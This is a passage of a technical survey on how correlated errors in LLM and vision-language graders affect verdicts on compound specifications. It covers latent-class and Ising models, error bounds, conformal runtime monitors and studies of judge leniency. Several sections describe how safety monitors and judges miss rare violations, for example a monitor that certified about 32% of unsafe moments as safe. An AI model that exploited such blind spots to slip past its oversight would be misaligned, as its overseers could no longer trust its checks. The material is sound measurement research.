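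Chen and colleagues narrow the range with outside information, such as a judge's measured accuracy. This may not be enough to estimate error correlation, because both explanations of the kitchen table imply the same accuracy on each atom.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating a query shows how much a grader's answer varies, but not whether it is right. If a grader answers yes in all of 100 calls about the same picture of a stove, those answers are either all right or all wrong, and repetition can't distinguish a consistent error from an easy item.

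Repeated calls can measure the within-item term of the earlier split, as they did when Khalaf and colleagues made 100 calls on each prompt, but not the across-item term. If the grader answers yes on an item with probability 0.9, its error probability is 0.1 if the atom holds and 0.9 if it doesn't, and we need a true label to know which applies.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight language models judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 easier items, the intraclass correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed the verdicts were independent given the true label counted consistency as evidence of accuracy, and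 it underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset.

Adding a beta-binomial correlation parameter greatly improved the nominal 95% intervals for the false-accept rate. On the easier items, they contained the value from human labels 90% of the time, whereas the independent model's intervals had missed it in all 42 settings. The correlated model assumes that acceptance rates follow a beta distribution and that a judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It also needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate the correlation reliably, and it fails completely if a judge never changes its answer.

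### Several judges and one hidden answer

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. Several raters answer the same question about each item, and the method assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. It starts by guessing each true answer, perhaps by majority vote. It then estimates every rater's error rates from those guesses, uses the rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Such models are called *latent-class models* because each item belongs to a hidden class, here "true" or "false".

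If raters' errors are independent given the true label, three raters are just enough to estimate error rates without true labels. Their yes/no answers can form eight patterns, which gives seven free frequencies for seven unknowns (the share of true yeses and two error rates per rater). Four raters give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the independence assumption can be tested. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) solves the equations for each trio among four classifiers and treats disagreement between the solutions as a sign of correlated errors. Agreement is weaker evidence of independence, because four copies of one deterministic judge would also pass the test, with every trio appearing to be perfect.

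Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption. An Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets, gives every pair of judges a coupling. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes yes and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is the true answer, then

$$P(J\mid Y=y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h^{(y)}_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}W^{(y)}_{jk}J_jJ_k\Big).$$

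The field $h_j$ sets how readily judge $j$ votes yes. A positive coupling $W_{jk}$ makes judges $j$ and $k$ more likely to vote yes together, and a negative one makes this less likely. If every coupling is zero, the judges' votes are independent given the answer, as Dawid and Skene assumed.

The paper gives an invented example with three judges, two of whom tend to vote alike. On one item, the votes are no, yes and yes. The probability that the true answer is yes is 3.8% when calculated with the correct couplings, but 96.8% when calculated from each judge's correct error rates assuming independence. The results differ because this vote pattern occurs only about 2 times in 10,000 when the answer is yes, whereas multiplying the separate rates gives 7%.

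The example is extreme. Two of its judges usually vote yes when the answer is no, and its pattern of votes occurs on only one item in 400. Across all eight patterns, the paper's probabilities imply that ignoring the dependence lowers accuracy only from about 86% to 84%.

The gains on real data were larger. Ten language models judged whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether news summaries were correct. The researchers fitted every statistical model without labels and used human or benchmark labels only to score the results.

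| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, separate couplings for each answer | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

These results are good evidence that the judges were dependent and that modelling the dependence helps to recover the true answers. They are weaker evidence of its size, because Balasubramanian and colleagues don't compare the couplings with error correlations measured from labels. The model also needs many judges. With separate couplings for each answer, three judges give seven frequencies from which to estimate 13 unknowns, while ten judges give 1,023 frequencies for 111 unknowns.

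Even a large surplus of frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) gives each group of dependent classifiers its own hidden variable, and notes that the resulting model is in general not identifiable. If all the classifiers share one hidden variable, that variable could be the true label, or it could be something like reply length if every judge favours long replies.

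### From several judges to several atoms

These models have one hidden answer per item and several votes on it. A specification graded by one model has several hidden answers per item and only one vote on each, which makes estimation much harder. Two atoms have four possible true states, and the pair of verdicts has three free probabilities in each state, so the errors have 12 unknowns. *On the construction of unbiased estimators for the group testing problem* (2018) uses the same 12 for a single test that screens for two diseases, and only four if the errors are independent. The probabilities of the true states add three more unknowns, for a total of 15, but a table of verdicts on two atoms has only three free frequencies.

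Adding more atoms doesn't solve the problem. With $n$ atoms there are $2^n-1$ free frequencies, but an unrestricted joint distribution of the true values already has that many unknowns before we count any errors.

To use an Ising model here, we would replace the single answer $Y$ with one true value per atom, and add couplings between the true values and between the errors. We would then need information beyond the verdicts, such as a labelled sample or additional graders, to tell the two sets of couplings apart.

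*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the relationships between several noisy labels on one item to recover each label's error rates. Its unknowns are one label's error rates, how often that label is true, and how the other noisy labels are distributed given its true value. These determine the joint distribution only if an error on one label is independent of the other noisy labels, given its true value. The method therefore finds the error rates by assuming that the errors are uncorrelated.

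### Removing one overall quality

Another approach is to remove the effect of each item's overall quality and check whether the verdicts are still correlated, as Sunkavalli did with essays. Educational testers developed the tools for this because students who do well on one question tend to do well on others. In *item response theory*, each student has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

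Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a language model's response as the student and the criteria in a rubric as the questions. A response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ the difficulty and $a_j$ the discrimination. The model assumes *local independence*, meaning that the verdicts on a response are independent once its quality is fixed.

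To test this assumption, they used a statistic called $Q_3$, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. For criteria $j$ and $l$, they estimated the quality $\tilde z_i$ of each response $i$ from the verdicts on all the other criteria. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each verdict $G$ and correlated what was left:

$$Q_3=\mathrm{corr}_i\big(G_{ij}-P_j(\tilde z_i),\;G_{il}-P_l(\tilde z_i)\big).$$

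GPT-5.5 judged 48 responses to each prompt, one criterion per call. An imprecise estimate of quality leaves some correlation between verdicts, so the researchers also simulated verdicts that satisfied local independence exactly and analysed them in the same way.

| Dataset | Correlation between verdicts | Q₃ | Q₃ in simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Science | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
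| RaR Science | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.108 |
| RubricBench | 0.106 | 0.062 | 0.078 |

On average, the pairs of criteria had no more residual correlation than pairs in the simulations, but pairs with similar wording had more. Among the most similarly worded pairs, 14% to 24% had a residual correlation above the redundancy threshold, compared with 10% to 12% in the simulations.

As with the essay scores, that excess may not be grading error at all. A response that gives a drug's dose will usually give the unit too, whatever its overall quality.

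The low averages don't show that the judge's errors are uncorrelated either, because Yazdani and colleagues infer quality from the same judge's verdicts. If polished writing makes the judge lenient on every criterion, their statistical model estimates a higher quality and the shared error disappears from the residuals. This may be partly why the residual correlations in Sunkavalli's study were much larger. That study estimated an essay's quality from all the models' scores together, so when one model scored an essay higher than the others did, the difference stayed in that model's residuals. The two studies also used different kinds of scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

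### Labelled items that stand in for unlabelled ones

Khalaf and colleagues use labels for some items to predict the error correlation on others. They assume that each prompt belongs to one of at most eight hidden types. A small neural network reads a numerical summary of the prompt's text and predicts the probability of each type, each classifier's answer given the type, and the true label given the answers so far. Within a type, the classifiers' answers are independent, but each answer shifts the probabilities of the types and so changes what the network predicts for the other classifiers. The hidden type plays the same role as glare in the kitchen pictures.

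Two classifiers answering one yes-or-no question can both be wrong only if they give the same answer. For a new prompt with text summary $\varphi$, the network therefore predicts a double error with probability

$$P(\text{both wrong}\mid\varphi)=\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}}P(X_i=X_j=x\mid\varphi)\,\big[1-P(Y=x\mid X_i=X_j=x,\varphi)\big].$$

Averaging this over the new prompts, along with the predicted error rates of the two classifiers, gives a predicted error correlation. Khalaf and colleagues compared these predictions with the correlations measured from labels the network had not seen. On six of seven tasks, the predictions were within 4% of the measured correlations on average. On the smallest task, a set of 1,865 reasoning questions, they were about 83% to 85% of the measured values.

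This is the best direct test of any method in this section because it compares predicted error correlations with real ones. But these correlations are between different models, or different settings of one model, answering the same question. To apply the method to one grader scoring many atoms, the network would need training labels for every atom, and the formula would have to include cases where two verdicts are both wrong but differ from each other, such as a missed flame and a missed cup. The unlabelled prompts also came from the same datasets as the labelled ones. If none of the labelled kitchens had glare, the network could not learn how glare affects the grader's errors.

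### Contradictions and controlled edits

Some errors are visible without labels because the verdicts contradict each other, as when a grader answers yes to both "the door is open" and "the door is closed". Let $d$ be the share of items on which the verdicts for two exactly opposite atoms contradict each other. A contradiction occurs when exactly one verdict is wrong, so

$$d=p_A+p_B-2p_{AB},$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the rate of double errors. If we already know that each atom has a 10% error rate, and 4% of items have contradictions, then $p_{AB}$ is 8% and phi is 0.78. This needs the two error rates, but no item with labels for both atoms.

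Contradictions can also help show whether errors on unrelated atoms coincide, which is the more useful question. Suppose we ask the grader two opposite questions about the stove and two about the cup in each of 1,000 pictures. The stove verdicts contradict each other in 60 pictures and the cup verdicts in 50. If these contradictions were independent, both would occur in about 3 pictures. If both occur in 20, the grader's errors on the two subjects cluster, and each of those 20 pictures contains at least two wrong verdicts.

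This check misses consistent mistakes, such as taking a closed door for an open one. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for classifiers. If they disagree, they can't all be perfect, but complete agreement rules out nothing. The paper uses this to build alarms that go off when judges disagree in ways that would be impossible if they all met a minimum accuracy.

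Comparative judgements allow similar checks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a judge changes its preference when two answers swap places, and how many of its preferences would have to change to form a consistent ranking. It matters where the contradictions fall as well as how many there are. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) warns that an average violation rate below 5% can hide violations concentrated in a minority of documents, which is the pattern that a shared blind spot would produce. (Comparing a grader's verdict on one rule alone with its verdict on the same rule inside a full list is another check of this kind.)

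Controlled edits can expose some of the grader's consistent mistakes. If a kitchen is photographed before and after moving only the cup from the counter to the floor, only the correct verdict on the cup changes. If the grader gives the same cup verdict both times, exactly one of the two is wrong. If its verdict on the stove changes, one of those is also wrong, and moving the cup may have caused the error. For text, deleting a warning from a reply without changing the dose would show whether the missing warning lowers the verdict on the dose, as a halo effect would.

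A researcher could look for a shared blind spot by changing each requirement in turn in the same scene and counting the scenes where the grader misses several changes. The CLIP-blind pairs tested something close to this, with one difference per pair of images. Edits can also mislead, because a verdict that changes in the wrong direction looks like a success, random variation can change a verdict without any edit, and digital editing can leave traces that affect the grader. Someone also has to confirm that each edit changed only one atom, though this is usually easier than labelling a whole specification.

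### Crossing atoms with graders

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. If a questionnaire gives correlated scores for honesty and diligence, the traits may go together, or some people may flatter themselves on every question. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod* design, which measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. If two traits correlate more strongly when measured by the same method than by different methods, their scores probably share some error from that method.

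In a specification, the atoms are the traits and the graders are the methods. Suppose a second grader checks the 1,000 kitchens from the start of this section. It also has 10% error rates, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. The two explanations of the original table now predict different results.

| Correlation between verdicts | If each grader's errors are independent | If each grader's errors coincide |
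|---|---|---|
| Stove and cup, same grader | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Stove and stove, different graders | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Stove and cup, different graders | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the correlation between the true values is 1 under the first explanation and 0.64 under the second. If two graders make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the true correlation multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8, which gives 0.64 under the first explanation and 0.41 under the second. The drop to 0.41 shows that part of the correlation within one grader's scores comes from shared errors.

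This estimate depends on the second grader not tending to make the same errors as the first. If glare caused both graders to misjudge both atoms in the same pictures, the three correlations would be 0.64, 1 and 0.64, just as they would be if the true values had a correlation of 0.64 and both graders were perfect. A second method that works differently, such as a sensor on the stove, would therefore be more informative than a second vision-language model.

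Existing data could be used to test whether scores on different criteria correlate more strongly within a judge than between judges. Feuer and colleagues had four judges score five criteria, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares six judges on six safety criteria for about 350 prompts, without any true labels. A much stronger correlation within judges would be evidence of errors particular to each judge, but errors that all the judges share would still look like real properties of the responses.

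## What can be guaranteed when the dependence is unknown?

The error rates of the separate atoms bound the error rate of a formula, however the errors depend on each other. Computing these bounds requires no second grader or model of blind spots. The bounds are often too wide to be useful, but labels for several atoms on the same items can narrow them.

### Adding error rates instead of multiplying them

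Suppose a grader makes 50 errors on each of ten atoms in 1,000 pictures, or 500 errors in total. These errors affect 500 pictures if no two fall on the same picture, but only 50 if the errors on every atom fall on the same 50 pictures. The grader therefore gets all ten atoms right on 50% to 95% of pictures. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 59.9%.

In general, the share of items with at least one error can't exceed the sum of the error rates $p_i$, and can't be lower than the largest of them. Hence

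$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i p_i\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all verdicts right})\;\le\;1-\max_i p_i .$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Some pattern of errors reaches each end, so we can't narrow the interval without more information. With 5% errors on every atom, it widens quickly:

| Atoms | Lower bound | Independence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
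| 5 | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |
| 50 | 0% | 7.7% | 95% |

The lower bound guarantees nothing once the error rates add up to 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this happens with four components that each work 75% of the time. With a 2% error rate per frame, it happens to "always" after 50 frames, less than two seconds of video.

The error rate of any formula, including one with "or", "not" or quantifiers, is also at most the sum of its atoms' error rates, because the final verdict can be wrong only if at least one atomic verdict is wrong. There is no matching lower bound, since errors on different atoms can cancel.

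For short formulas, independence is close to the lower bound, so it is nearly the most pessimistic assumption about how often every verdict is right. For missed violations it is far too optimistic. If $k$ atoms of a conjunction fail, and the grader's false-accept rates on such items are $a_i$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i a_i-(k-1)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all }k\text{ accepted})\;\le\;\min_i a_i .$$

If three atoms fail and the grader has a 10% false-accept rate on each, it could miss up to 10% of these violations, compared with 0.1% if its errors were independent. More failing atoms lower the upper bound only if the grader is more reliable on one of them. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends the same interval for safety controls unless someone has demonstrated independence. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail together between 0% and 10%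 of the time.

The false-accept rates in this formula must be measured on items where all $k$ atoms fail. Suppose each of the three kitchen requirements fails in half of all kitchens, and the grader falsely accepts each one in 10% of those, or 5% of all kitchens. If all three requirements fail in 5% of kitchens, every false accept could occur in those kitchens. The grader would then accept every kitchen that fails all three, even though its false-accept rate on each requirement is 10%.

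### What fuzzy rules for "and" assume

The bounds also apply to scores that are probabilities. In the first kitchen example, the three atoms scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so their chances of failing are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The chance that all three hold is between 0.65 and 0.80. Each of three common rules for "and" gives the right answer under one pattern of dependence.

| Rule | Result | When it gives the right probability |
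|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz: add the scores, subtract one less than their number, and replace a negative result with 0 | 0.65 | No two atoms ever fail together |
| Product | 0.684 | The atoms fail independently |
| Minimum | 0.80 | The stove and table-edge atoms fail only when the cup atom also fails |

With a pass mark of 0.7, the scores don't determine whether the kitchen should pass, because the probability of the conjunction could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80. The average score, 0.883, is above the upper bound, so it can't be that probability under any pattern of dependence. The interval assumes that each score is calibrated among pictures that share all three scores, which calibrating the atoms separately doesn't guarantee.

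The three rules belong to a continuous family, the Frank t-norms. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2019), in *Conjunction of Conditional Events and T-norms*, show that for two logically unrelated statements, every consistent probability for the conjunction corresponds to some member of this family. For three statements, they show that the product and the minimum are always consistent choices. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) proves that the minimum remains consistent even when it also sets the probability of every pair. The Łukasiewicz rule can fail in that case. If three atoms each score 0.5, it gives every pair a probability of 0, but three events can't each have a probability of 0.5 if no two of them can occur together. The rule still gives a correct lower bound for each conjunction taken separately.

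In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Multi-Agent RL for Interpretability and Probabilistic Decision Making*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let a designer choose the dependence with a parameter $J$. Setting $J$ to −1 gives the Łukasiewicz rule, 0 gives the product and 1 gives the minimum, with a quadratic curve through the three points. For the stove and cup scores of 0.9 and 0.8, setting $J$ to 0.5 gives a conjunction of about 0.753. This corresponds to a phi of 0.27, so $J$ is not a correlation coefficient. The curve can also go slightly outside the bounds. For these scores, it falls to 0.699 when $J$ is about −0.83, below the lower bound of 0.7.

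None of this applies when the scores are degrees of truth. If a jar is "near the edge" to degree 0.6 and "not near the edge" to degree 0.4, the minimum gives their conjunction a degree of 0.4, which can make sense for a borderline jar. If the scores were probabilities, the conjunction would have probability 0 because it is a contradiction.

Taking the minimum also works for physical margins, without any assumption about dependence. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each safety condition is from failing. If a robot must stay at least 1 metre from every pedestrian, and two pedestrians are 1.4 and 1.1 metres away, the margins are 0.4 and 0.1 metres. The margin of the whole rule is exactly the smaller one, 0.1 metres. Dependence matters only when the monitor has to estimate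 the margins from images.

### Narrowing the bounds with joint error rates

Labels for two or three atoms on the same items provide joint error rates, which rule out some patterns of dependence. In the earlier example of three atoms with 10% error rates, both verdicts in each pair were wrong in 5% of pictures.

| Rates used | All three verdicts right | All three verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single atoms | 70% to 90% | 0% to 10% |
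| Single atoms and pairs | 80% to 85% | 0% to 5% |
| Single atoms, assuming independence | 72.9% | 0.1% |

The pair rates cut the first interval from 20 points to 5 and exclude the independence estimate.

For more atoms, a computer can find the bounds with a *linear program*, which minimises or maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. Each of $m$ atoms can be right or wrong, so there are $2^m$ patterns of errors, and the unknowns are their probabilities. These can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must match the measured rates. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest probabilities that these constraints allow for the pattern with no errors. As with the Fréchet bounds, some distribution reaches each end of the interval, so no method can give a narrower interval from the same rates.

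Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four AI agents that ran the same model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The data concern agent failures rather than grader errors, but the calculation would be the same.

| Success rates used | Interval if the measured rates were exact | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Also groups of three (14 rates) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

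The certified bounds are much lower because the measured rates come from a limited sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues put a confidence interval around every rate, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence, and took the lowest value compatible with them. With the ten rates, sampling uncertainty lowers the bound by 26 points, far more than the width of the interval left by the unknown dependence. Adding the groups of three raised the certified bound by 16.6 points on the same data.

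A direct calculation does better here because all four agents worked on every task. The observed 53.3% gives a 95% lower bound of about 50% without any linear program. The program is useful when nobody has observed the full combination, for example if annotators label only three of a specification's atoms on each picture. It needs much more computation for long formulas, because ten atoms have 1,024 error patterns and twenty have about a million. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest dividing larger systems into parts and combining the certificates, though this gives looser bounds.

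### Fitting a model of the dependence

A statistical model can give a single estimate where the linear program gives an interval. Reliability engineers often use the one-factor Gaussian copula, which has the same kind of hidden normal scores as the tetrachoric correlation, except that all the scores depend partly on one shared factor. We can fit the model to single and pair rates, calculate how often all components succeed together, and resample the data to get a confidence bound.

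Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a bound can become less trustworthy as the sample grows. They used the two earlier distributions, which have the same single and pair rates but different rates of complete success, 39.2% for the one that follows the Gaussian model and 33.0% for the one that doesn't. In 200 simulations at each sample size, they checked how often the model's 95% lower bound was below the true success rate, which should happen about 95% of the time.

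| Tasks in the sample | Gaussian model correct | Gaussian model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

With more data, the model's bound moves closer to 39.2%, even when the true value is 33.0%. The safety margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but the 6.2-point gap stays the same. The linear program's lower bound was below the true value in all 1,600 simulations, so it was more conservative than its stated 95% level required.

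The second distribution is the worst one compatible with the pair rates, so these results don't show that fitted models usually fail. In Kohli's data, a beta-binomial model closely matched how often all nine judges were right and how often all nine were wrong. But checking this required the counts of unanimous answers, because the pair rates alone would not have shown whether the model was correct.

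### Testing the whole formula

If every item in a random sample has labels for all the atoms, we can count how often the whole formula's result is wrong without knowing the dependence. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that a grader gets all ten atoms right at least 95% of the time. Fifty-nine items with no errors are enough, which takes 590 labels. If the engineer instead tests each atom on a separate sample and adds the error rates, each rate must be at most 0.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence for all ten atoms together takes about 1,060 items per atom with no errors, or 10,600 labels.

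The usual calculation assumes that the engineer fixes the sample size in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that the engineer can stop at any time. To test whether a success rate is above 80%, the engineer can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and certify the system if the score reaches 20. Twenty-six successes in a row are enough. If the true rate is 80% or lower, the chance of ever certifying the system is at most 5%. This bound doesn't require the items to be independent, but it does require the chance of success on the next item to stay at or below 80% whatever the earlier results were. Frames from one easy recording could break this condition and lead to a false certificate.

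Calibration can apply to the whole formula too. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studied a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Each system's safety proof depended on two assumptions. For each assumption, a separate monitor estimated the probability that it held, and the study tried several ways to combine the two estimates.

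| Method | Calibration error, car | Calibration error, vehicle | Worst overconfidence, car | Worst overconfidence, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.207 | 0.196 |
| Square of the product | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.204 | −0.038 |
| Weighted average | 0.349 | 0.212 | 0.659 | 0.428 |
| Logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.108 | 0.155 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.285 | 0.141 | 0.679 | 0.270 |

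Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often both assumptions held. The last two methods learned from examples that recorded both monitors and both assumptions together. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error on both systems, although its lead on the underwater vehicle was small compared with the variation between runs. The Bayesian method did worse than the product, so training on joint data doesn't always help. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence on the underwater vehicle but had almost no effect on the car.

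Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. This is true for "or". For "and", a shared cause makes the product of calibrated probabilities too low, which is still conservative, but negative dependence makes it too high.

A monitor that combines estimates across time steps can calibrate them before or after combining them. Hoxha and colleagues compared the two orders using *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on labelled data to correct later estimates. They ran a monitor on labelled episodes and recorded how much it overestimated the true margins. For a 90% guarantee, they took a value that about 90% of those errors didn't exceed, called the *conformal radius*, and subtracted it from later estimates. A smaller radius lets the monitor certify more situations as safe.

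One monitor estimated the margins at each step, so its radius had to cover the worst error in the whole time window. The other learned to estimate the smallest margin in the window directly, so its radius covered only the error in that estimate. The baseline divided the permitted 10% failure rate among all the predicates and time steps, which is safe under any dependence for the same reason that adding error rates is. The rule in the table requires the way ahead to stay clear throughout the window.

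| Setting and length of window | Calibrated before combining | Calibrated after combining | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossing, 1 step | 0.21 | 0.33 | 1.36 |
| Simulated crossing, 4 steps | 0.38 | 0.39 | 3.76 |
| Simulated crossing, 16 steps | 2.25 | 0.56 | 6.68 |
| Waymo driving data, 1 step | 0.91 | 0.81 | 2.01 |
| Waymo driving data, 4 steps | 1.64 | 0.82 | 3.00 |
| Waymo driving data, 16 steps | 2.94 | 1.91 | 5.49 |

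For the longest window at the crossing, calibrating after combining certified 87% of moments as safe, compared with 60% for calibrating before combining and 36% for the baseline. For each method, at least 99.7% of the certified moments were in fact safe. The better order is less clear for a stronger guarantee that covers every moment of an episode at once. For that guarantee, calibrating before combining gave the smaller radius on the Waymo data, but not at the crossing.

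The guarantee is an average over all moments, so it can hold even when the monitor makes many errors on rare violations. For one rule on the Waymo data, only 4% of moments were unsafe. The monitor calibrated after combining met its 90% target, but it certified about 32% of those unsafe moments as safe. A random sample of kitchens would have the same weakness if few of them broke the specification.

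### New formulas and new conditions

A test of the whole formula applies only to that formula and the conditions tested. A new specification needs new labels if annotators recorded only whether each kitchen passed overall, or if it contains an atom they didn't label. If they labelled every atom, the same kitchens can test any new formula built from those atoms, although they may include too few violations of it to be informative.

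Hoxha and colleagues fixed a family of formulas in advance to avoid repeating the work for each one. At the crossing, the family contained 70 basic temporal statements and every formula that joins them with "and" or "or". For each labelled episode, they took the largest scaled error across all 70, then calculated a single radius from these maxima. If every basic estimate is within its allowance, so is any minimum or maximum of them, which means the radius covers the whole family. The maxima also reflect any dependence between the errors, so it doesn't have to be modelled. When errors coincide, the largest error in an episode is little bigger than a typical one, whereas scattered errors make it more likely that an episode contains a large one.

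A radius for just one formula is never larger, and the monitor can calculate it from the stored errors without new labels. But both radii require future episodes to resemble the labelled ones. If glare affects 5% of pictures in the labelled sample and 20% in winter, labels from summer don't support a guarantee for winter. The linear program has the same limitation. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their certificates don't apply to a different mix of tasks or a new version of a model.

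### Keeping several possible scenes

A system that can't guarantee that a single description of a scene is correct can keep several. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, ask a vision-language model about each atom and multiply the probabilities to score every combination of true and false atoms. They discard impossible combinations, such as those that put one object in two places, and keep the most probable of the rest until their total probability reaches a target, such as 90%. A planner then looks for actions that work in every combination kept.

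With GPT-4.1 as the grader, a version of this method that adjusts the target to find a workable plan succeeded on 32.6% of tasks with stacked blocks, compared with 16.7% for planning from the single best guess. On tasks with groceries, success rose from 70.7% to 80.0%.

Multiplication still assumes independence, so Azran and Keren tested what happens when that assumption is false. They simulated a shared nuisance, such as bad lighting, that reversed the probabilities of a group of atoms together, for example from 0.99 to 0.01. The nuisance occurred in up to half of cases. The method was given the correct average probability for each atom but no information about the dependence.

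If five atoms each have a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, depending on a shared nuisance that occurs half the time, then the two combinations in which they are all true or all false have a total probability of 95%. But each atom's average probability is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives all 32 combinations equal probability, and it takes 29 of them to reach 90%.

In the tests, the sets were up to 4.6 times as large as they would have been with the dependence known. The average gap between a set's claimed probability and its probability under the simulated dependence was at most 4.4 percentage points. Many individual sets still fell short, and in one series of household scenes only 27% reached the 90% target.

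The sets contained the true scene in 84% to 98% of cases, while the single best guess was right in as few as 3.8%. The 3.8% figure provides little evidence about correlation. The best guess hardly changed until the nuisance occurred in half of cases, when every affected atom had a probability of exactly 0.5. At that probability, the best guess was uninformative about those atoms, whether or not their errors were correlated. Even before the researchers added the nuisance, the best guess was right in only 19.2% of the same grocery scenes.

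Azran and Keren acknowledge that they imposed the correlation and did not estimate it from a model's real errors, so the gap of 4.4 points applies to their simulations and is not a general bound. Suppose ten atoms have 5% error rates and form five pairs, with errors that always coincide within a pair and are independent between pairs. A set built by multiplying the atoms' probabilities would contain the best guess and the ten combinations that differ from it in one atom, with a calculated probability of 91%. Because errors come in pairs, a single error never occurs, and the set contains the true scene only when there are no errors, which is 77% of the time.

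## Do separate prompts or additional models make the errors independent?

A designer can try to remove the dependence between errors instead of bounding it, usually by asking about each atom in a separate call or by using more than one model. Separate calls stop verdicts from influencing each other within a reply, but they don't make hard items easier to grade. Using different models can help with hard items, but only to the extent that different items are hard for different models.

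### The same rule, alone and in a list

The other questions in a prompt can change a verdict a great deal. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge 500 conversations between a person and an AI against 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one condition, the judge saw all 57 rules and gave a verdict on each in a single reply. In the other, it saw one rule per call, plus any rules needed to interpret that rule. They made every call five times.

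Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules had significantly different violation rates when judged alone than when judged with the full list, and the judge was almost always more lenient with the full list. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it judged the full list. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as "be creative", but the judges also became more lenient on a rule about preventing imminent real-world harm.

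The study has no true labels, so it doesn't show which condition gives more accurate verdicts. A judge asked only whether a reply breaks the rule "be creative" may well be too strict. The study also doesn't measure whether errors are correlated, and a uniform increase in leniency would add little correlation. But the results do show that error rates measured one rule at a time may not apply to a system that puts every rule in one prompt.

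Liao and colleagues also compared the judge's verdict on a whole ruleset with the verdict implied by its separate calls, counting a violation of any rule as a violation of the set. The two verdicts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57. Leniency probably isn't the only reason for the increase, because more calls also give more chances for a random error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of calls, and these errors are independent, 57 calls about a harmless reply will produce at least one false report 44% of the time. Separate calls can therefore make a satisfied specification fail more often, just as scattered errors did with the ten atoms that all held.

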